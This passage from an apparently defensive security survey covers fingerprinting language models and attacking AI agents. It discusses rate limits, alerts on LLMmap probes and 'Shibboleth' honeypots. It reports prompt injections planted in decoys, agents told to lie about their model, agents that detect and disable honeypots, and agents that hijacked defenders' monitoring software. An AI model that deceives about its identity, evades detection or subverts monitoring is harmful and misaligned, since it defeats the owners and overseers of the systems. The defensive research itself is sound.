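| Alert on repeated trivial messages or requests for many models | Nothing directly, but the owner learns of the scan | Scanners with new or varied wording |
| Restrict model downloads and outgoing connections | Attempts to make the server contact an attacker's address | Questions to the model |

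The camping shop can put a model server on a private network without affecting customers, because only the shop's own server needs to contact it. The key for that connection should stay on the shop's server and never reach the customer's browser. Customers can still fingerprint the model through the chat page, because the page passes their questions to it.

### Eight questions under a rate limit

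A rate limit sets how many messages one visitor may send in a given time. It mainly affects people who need to send many messages, and fingerprinting a model takes very few. The camping shop might limit each internet address to either 20 messages an hour or three a day. The table shows how long a visitor would have to wait between the first message and the last under each limit.

| Activity | Messages to the shop | Wait at 20 an hour | Wait at 3 a day |
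|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap's first three probes, about 90% accurate | 3 | None | None |
| All eight probes, 95.3% accurate | 8 | None | 2 days |
| Thirty ordinary prompts, about 90% accurate | 30 | 1 hour | 9 days |
| The greetings that one address sent to Zenity Labs' decoys | 20,952 | About 44 days | About 19 years |
| A scan that greets each of 100,000 servers once | 1 | None | None |

The hourly limit stops the flood of greetings but has no effect on the eight-question test. The daily limit delays the test by only two days, and it would cut off the tent customer after three messages. An attacker could also avoid that delay by sending the probes from several addresses, because LLMmap doesn't need them to come from the same visitor.

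The last row shows why rate limits can also miss a mass scan. The scanner sends 100,000 messages in total, but no single server receives enough to reach its limit. A company that monitors many servers can notice this pattern. GreyNoise, for example, recommends that operators limit traffic from networks it has linked to scanning through its decoys.

Rate limits hinder trial-and-error attacks more than they hinder reconnaissance. An attacker who needs 200 attempts at a prompt injection would have to wait nine hours under the hourly limit. This makes reconnaissance more attractive, because it can reduce the number of attempts needed.

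### Which questions should raise an alarm

GreyNoise and Zenity Labs both advise operators to set alerts for the short messages that scanners repeat. On a private model server, a one-word greeting from an unknown address is suspicious because only the owner's programs should contact it. Many genuine conversations on the shop's chat page begin with a greeting, so the shop should instead look for repetition, such as one address sending the same question in dozens of new conversations.

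LLMmap's original probes are also easy to notice. *AdaptPrint* ran the eight questions through two existing security filters. A filter for prompt injection flagged three, and a filter for attempts to bypass safety training flagged four. *AdaptPrint*'s own questions passed both filters every time. Most of them had also passed the off-topic filter that blocked nearly all of LLMmap's.

An alert can therefore catch someone who uses a published tool unchanged, but how useful it is also depends on how often that happens. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, five of which are LLMmap tests. If the alert catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, someone has to read about 105 conversations to find them. Requiring several flagged messages in one conversation would reduce false alarms, but an attacker can start a new conversation for each probe.

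### Whether to publish the model's name

According to *AdaptPrint*, services keep their model secret so that they can change models freely, customise the service and reduce their exposure to attacks designed for one model. Secrecy does improve security for a model as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, against which attacks prepared on other models seldom succeeded in Dziemian and colleagues' tests. Publishing the model's name would save an attacker the work of identifying it and deprive the operator of a chance to notice the probes.

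Knowing the name of a less robust model gives an attacker almost no extra help. Secrecy protects only against attackers who can't or won't send a few questions. An operator should assume that a determined attacker will identify the model, and should limit the assistant's permissions accordingly.

Disclosing the model helps customers judge what the service can do and whether its price is fair, and it lets the model's owner check that the operator is following the licence. Disguising the model hinders customers and model owners as well as attackers. If the plugin company rewrote every answer to confuse LLMmap, the camping shop's owner would find it harder to check whether she was getting the model she had paid for. GhostPrint shows that a provider could have a financial reason to cause this confusion.

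Naming only the model's family is probably a poor compromise, because Hofer and colleagues' attack strings kept much of their effect on larger models in the same family. The family name would be enough for an attacker using such strings, but a customer comparing prices or repeating a test would still need the exact version. A better compromise is to give customers and auditors the exact version under contract. The public may still work it out, but the people with the strongest reason to check the model won't have to rely on a fingerprint.

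## Shibboleth: identifying an attacker's model from a honeypot

Attackers also use language models, and the owner of a system under attack may want to know which one. If an AI agent breaks into the camping shop's server, the shop is limited to passive and blind fingerprinting, based on the requests the agent sends and the commands it runs on the server. Unlike Zhao and colleagues with AgentTrace, the shop can't set the agent's task.

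Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, identified the model (DeepSeek) and harness (Hermes Agent) used in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues present a method that doesn't need such a mistake, using honeypots in which an agent has to reveal something about itself before it can collect a fake reward. Defenders could use the results to track which models and harnesses attackers choose over time, and to test their defences against the same software.

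### Earlier decoys and prompt injection

The first decoys of this kind tried to detect AI agents, but not to identify the model behind them. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy SSH (remote-login) servers at ten internet addresses. They planted prompt injections in the login message, the output of commands and some files. An ordinary attack script could not follow the planted instructions, and a person would need several seconds to read them and type a reply. The researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

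In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents, about one per million attempts. In one of the detected sessions, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, so the attacker was probably a person. These figures date from 2024 and early 2025 and don't indicate how many attackers use agents now.

Newer models recognise this kind of prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues adapted a published injection to request the agent's model name and compared it with one of their own decoys on five models, including Claude Opus 5. The decoy obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection obtained it in none of 30. Agents often replied to the injection, but their replies were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name that the injection had supplied.

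The injection also exposed the decoy. The researchers examined 21 of the 30 runs, excluding those in which the agent had seen the word "trap" in the lab machine's name. In all 21, the agent called the text a prompt injection, and in 12 it also called the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but warned their operator. No agent treated the other decoy's request for a model name as hostile during the attack.

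### How a shibboleth trap works

The name comes from a biblical story in which the way people pronounced "shibboleth" revealed where they came from. A shibboleth trap is a decoy service that requires an input which different agents are likely to give differently. The researchers' main example is an MCP server that appears to hold the keys for updating software at electricity substations. An agent goes through three steps to get them:

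1. It connects, and the server requires the name of the model it uses. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server request text from the client's model, so the requirement looks plausible, although the researchers added the name field themselves.
2. It requests the keys, and the server requires three short documents: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The server rejects text that is very short or that repeats an earlier document.
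3. It receives fake keys once the server has accepted the last document.

Nothing in this exchange tells the model to abandon its task. The agent supplies the name and the documents because it needs the keys. The researchers built four traps:

| Trap | What it imitates | Evidence it collects |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | A store of deployment keys | Model name, writing |
| A2A desk | An office that approves technical changes, reached through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents | Model name, harness name, writing |
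| SSH server | A machine that runs automated jobs | Model name, harness name |
| Fleet controller | A system that updates many machines | Effects of the harness's settings |

### Measuring how much an input reveals

Pasquini and colleagues call each action that an attacker can take on the decoy a gate. A login is a gate, and so is each document. They define a gate's discriminative power as

$$\delta(g)=\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\,g(A_{c'})\big)\big]$$

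Here *c* and *c′* are two configurations, each a model in a harness, and *g(A<sub>c</sub>)* gives the probability of each input that an agent with configuration *c* might supply. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if two agents behave identically and 1 if they never give the same input. Suppose there are only two agents, with these invented habits:

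| Gate | Input | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username for a login | "admin" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| | "root" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First words of a log entry | A ticket number | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| | The time | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| | Anything else | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The username has a discriminative power δ of 0.10, and the log entry has 0.70. If both agents are equally common, the best guess from one input is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, which is 55% for the username and 85% for the log entry. With many configurations, the average δ can be high even when the gate can't separate some pair, such as two versions of one model.

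The researchers can't calculate δ for free text, so they estimate it by experiment. Claude Opus 5 designs a trap, several agents attack it, and another agent tries to sort the recorded attacks by the software behind them. The researchers then ask the attacking agents whether the service looked like a decoy, and another agent revises the trap. These trials use the five hardest to identify of the 15 models on which the researchers later measure accuracy, so the traps may suit those models better than new ones.

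### A valid name first, then the writing

Asking an agent for its model's name is a form of banner grabbing, and the answers are as unreliable in the honeypot as in a chat window. In 32% of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name. Most of the false names were older models or placeholders. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, and 12 gave GPT-4o. Agents often tried several names, and Claude Sonnet 5 once gave six false ones before its own.

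The rule is to accept the first name that has the right format, refers to a real language model and isn't on a list of common false names. It is right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given. If the agent gives its true name at any point in a run, the rule almost always identifies it. Rejecting a false name also helps, because the agent usually tries again, but if the error message includes an example, the agent will copy it.

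If an agent gives no valid name, a classifier examines its documents. It counts sequences of two to five characters within words and gives more weight to those that appear in fewer texts. The average over an agent's documents is its fingerprint *f*. As in the open-set version of LLMmap, the classifier then picks the model *m* whose stored fingerprint *T<sub>m</sub>* is most similar:

$$\hat m=\arg\max_m\ \cos(f-\mu,\ T_m-\mu)$$

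where *μ* is the average of all the fingerprints in the database. Subtracting it reduces the effect of what every model writes, such as the words that a log entry always contains. More complex classifiers did no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

### Results for 15 models

The researchers ran six simulated attacks on each trap for each pairing of model and harness. They used the harnesses Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, and ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each run had one of seven tasks, such as gaining access, copying data or leaving a way back in. A random guess would be right 7% of the time.

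| Evidence | MCP server | A2A desk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | 45% | 54% |
| Both | 91% | 92% |
| Both, with a harness absent from training | 90% | 92% |
| Writing only, with a task absent from training | 36% | 54% |

The headline accuracy of 90% to 92% therefore comes mostly from agents that state their own names, and the writing classifier adds two or three percentage points. Accuracy also holds up on unfamiliar harnesses and tasks mainly because the name rule needs no training. The writing classifier lost nine points on the MCP server when the task was new.

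Accuracy varied between models. Across the traps that identify models, the combined method recognised Grok-4.6 every time and Qwen3.8-Max 98% of the time, but Mistral-Medium-3.5 and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL only 82% each and Hy3 79%. Hy3 was the least likely to give a usable name (69%), and its writing made up for some of the missing names. Writing alone identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. Some false names were also hard to catch. On the SSH server, GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes left off "Flash" and gave its name as GLM-5.3, which was another model in the test.

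The choice of models also limits the findings, because the most capable proprietary models mostly refused the attack tasks. The researchers could include Claude Opus 5 only through a programme that gives security professionals wider access. The results may not apply to an attacker who has bypassed another leading model's refusals.

### Probing the harness

The harness has little effect on what the model writes, so identifying it takes different evidence. The fleet controller requires no name or document. It has three probes that look like ordinary steps in repairing a failed update:

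| Probe | What the decoy does | What differs between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Masking of secrets | Shows three fake credentials in different formats | Which credentials the harness hides from the model, and how |
| Command time limit | Waits 150 seconds before answering a request | When the harness ends the command, or lets the model do something else meanwhile |
| Scheduling of tool calls | Requires checks on several machines | Whether the requests arrive together or one after another |

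Masking works as a probe because the model sometimes treats a shortened credential as complete and tries to log in with it, so the decoy receives the shortened version. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each mask two of the three formats, but not the same two, while OpenCode and Claude Code mask none.

Each probe *p* leaves a set *H<sub>p</sub>* of harnesses that could have produced the result, and the answer must lie in all of these sets:

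$$S=\bigcap_p H_p$$

If an agent logs in with an unmasked copy of the one credential that both Hermes Agent and OpenClaw mask, only OpenCode and Claude Code remain among the four harnesses. The way the slow request ends may then rule out one of them. These rules come from the default settings of about twenty harnesses, so the trap can recognise some that have never attacked it. An update that changes a default would make the rule based on it wrong.

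The trap identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, the identification was based on evidence that only the harness could have produced, and it was always correct. In another 47%, the evidence pointed to the right harness, but the model could have produced it, for instance by setting its own time limit. Of the six errors, three occurred because the model's own choices led the rules to the wrong harness, and three occurred in sessions that ended after four to six requests. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so that harness's result could partly reflect the model.

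### Agents with orders to hide their model

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the A2A desk by instructing six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name. The false names belonged to real models outside the group of 15. Agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the name rule's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as low, because it accepts any valid name before analyzing the writing.

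The writing classifier's score fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. The 81% is well above the 54% in the main test, probably because these runs covered only six models and one task, so 77% may be optimistic.

Shibboleth suggests accepting the model name an agent gives only if the database holds a writing sample from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This raised combined accuracy from 8% to 79% on agents instructed to lie about their model, and did not reduce accuracy on agents without that instruction. But it worked because all three false names were missing from the database. An attacker could defeat it by choosing the name of a common model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule also gives up the main advantage of stated names, that they can reveal a model the defender has never tested. In a small live deployment, one honeypot recorded an agent that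 identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, and neither the model nor the harness was in the study. A defender could keep both kinds of evidence and treat any disagreement as a sign of deception.

The instruction to lie affected only the name. An attacker could also have a second model rewrite every document. This defence worked well against LLMmap, but nobody has reported testing it against these traps.

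### Trace and shell commands

Trace, which Ediga and Chattopadhyay presented in 2026, identifies the model family from the commands an agent types on a honeypot, without needing a name or a document. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace was right in 98% of sessions, compared with 45% to 54% for their own writing classifier.

Trace had an easier task. It chose among seven models, each from a different family, so it never had to separate two versions of the same model. Its training and test sessions came from the same source, and all used one scenario resembling a hacking competition. This matters because a classifier can learn how a model approaches one particular problem, as tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues showed.

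An agent's commands could still help identify its model when the attacker has forbidden it to state its name, because an agent that has broken into a machine has to type commands to do anything there. The SSH trap in *Say Shibboleth* records these commands, but its developers have not yet used them to identify models.

### Whether agents recognise decoys

All of these methods depend on the agent interacting with the decoy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested how easily an attacking agent can recognise a honeypot. It used three open models of about 30 billion parameters and three common open-source honeypots, one imitating an SSH server and two imitating industrial equipment. Half the agents received only the raw results of their scans. The others also received an explanation of known signs of a honeypot and a rule for classifying a system as one.

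The agents given the explanation identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% for those without it. Both groups encountered the same signs at nearly the same rate, so the explanation helped the models interpret the signs. The informed agents almost never mistook the real service for a decoy (0.7%), though the test included only one real service, also an SSH server.

Even without help, the models recognised the SSH decoy 68% of the time, compared with 11% for the industrial decoys. Gemma 4 identified the SSH decoy in all 48 cases. It noticed, for example, that the server accepted several nonsensical combinations of username and password. The models' training data probably contains much more about SSH than about industrial protocols.

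Researchers have published the weaknesses of these well-known honeypots for years, but an agent with a list of those weaknesses might not recognise a newly designed trap. This advantage may be temporary. The developers of the shibboleth traps have published their code, and they expect any deception to lose its effect once people know about it. They hope automated design will produce new traps quickly enough to keep up. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes a system that uses a language model to find flaws in a honeypot's realism, and notes that attackers could do the same.

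*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes an attack system that abandons a machine if it seems to be a honeypot. If more capable or better informed agents leave honeypots early, the defender's records will overrepresent less capable or less informed ones, and a count of models in those records will not show what attackers use in general.

The agent can also attack the honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues changed the data that one of the industrial honeypots displayed and stopped another from responding. Basic checks still reported the second one as running, and its log contained no trace of the attack, so a defender can't assume that a honeypot with an empty log has had no visitors.

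### The software and the person behind it

Identifying the model and harness, even with certainty, doesn't reveal who is attacking, because thousands of people may use the same model and anyone can download an open one.

Identifying the model and harness used in two attacks can help connect them, especially if few attackers use that combination. Suppose other evidence gives a 9% chance that one group carried out both attacks (odds of 1 to 10), and both attacks used the same model and harness. If 30% of attackers use that combination, the match multiplies the odds by 1/0.3, and the chance rises to 25%. If only 1% use it, the chance rises to 91%. This assumes that a group never changes its software and that the honeypots always identify it correctly, so the real gain would be smaller.

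Investigators have traditionally identified attackers by their methods, but an agent can copy those. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In ten attacks on a simulated company network, 55% to 80% of the agents' techniques appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers conclude that individuals can now pass for state-backed groups. This goes beyond their evidence, because they compared lists of techniques and did not test whether experienced investigators would be fooled.

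In eight of the ten attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control other machines. None of the profiles describes this behavior. It probably came from the model or its harness, which all five imitations shared, so an investigator would be wrong to treat it as the signature of one group.

Identifying the model may at least show investigators which company to ask about the attacker. White and colleagues suggest that investigators could trace a scam to the company whose model the scammer used. That company may have records of its customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) develops this idea for individual sessions. The defender plants markers in text that the agent will read, and the vendor searches its records for a session that contains them. The paper also tests the method against attackers who reword the text to remove the markers.

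This depends on the vendor's cooperation, and it fails if the attacker runs an open model on their own machine. Even a successful search identifies only an account, and in Google's cases of stolen access to language models, that account belonged to a victim.
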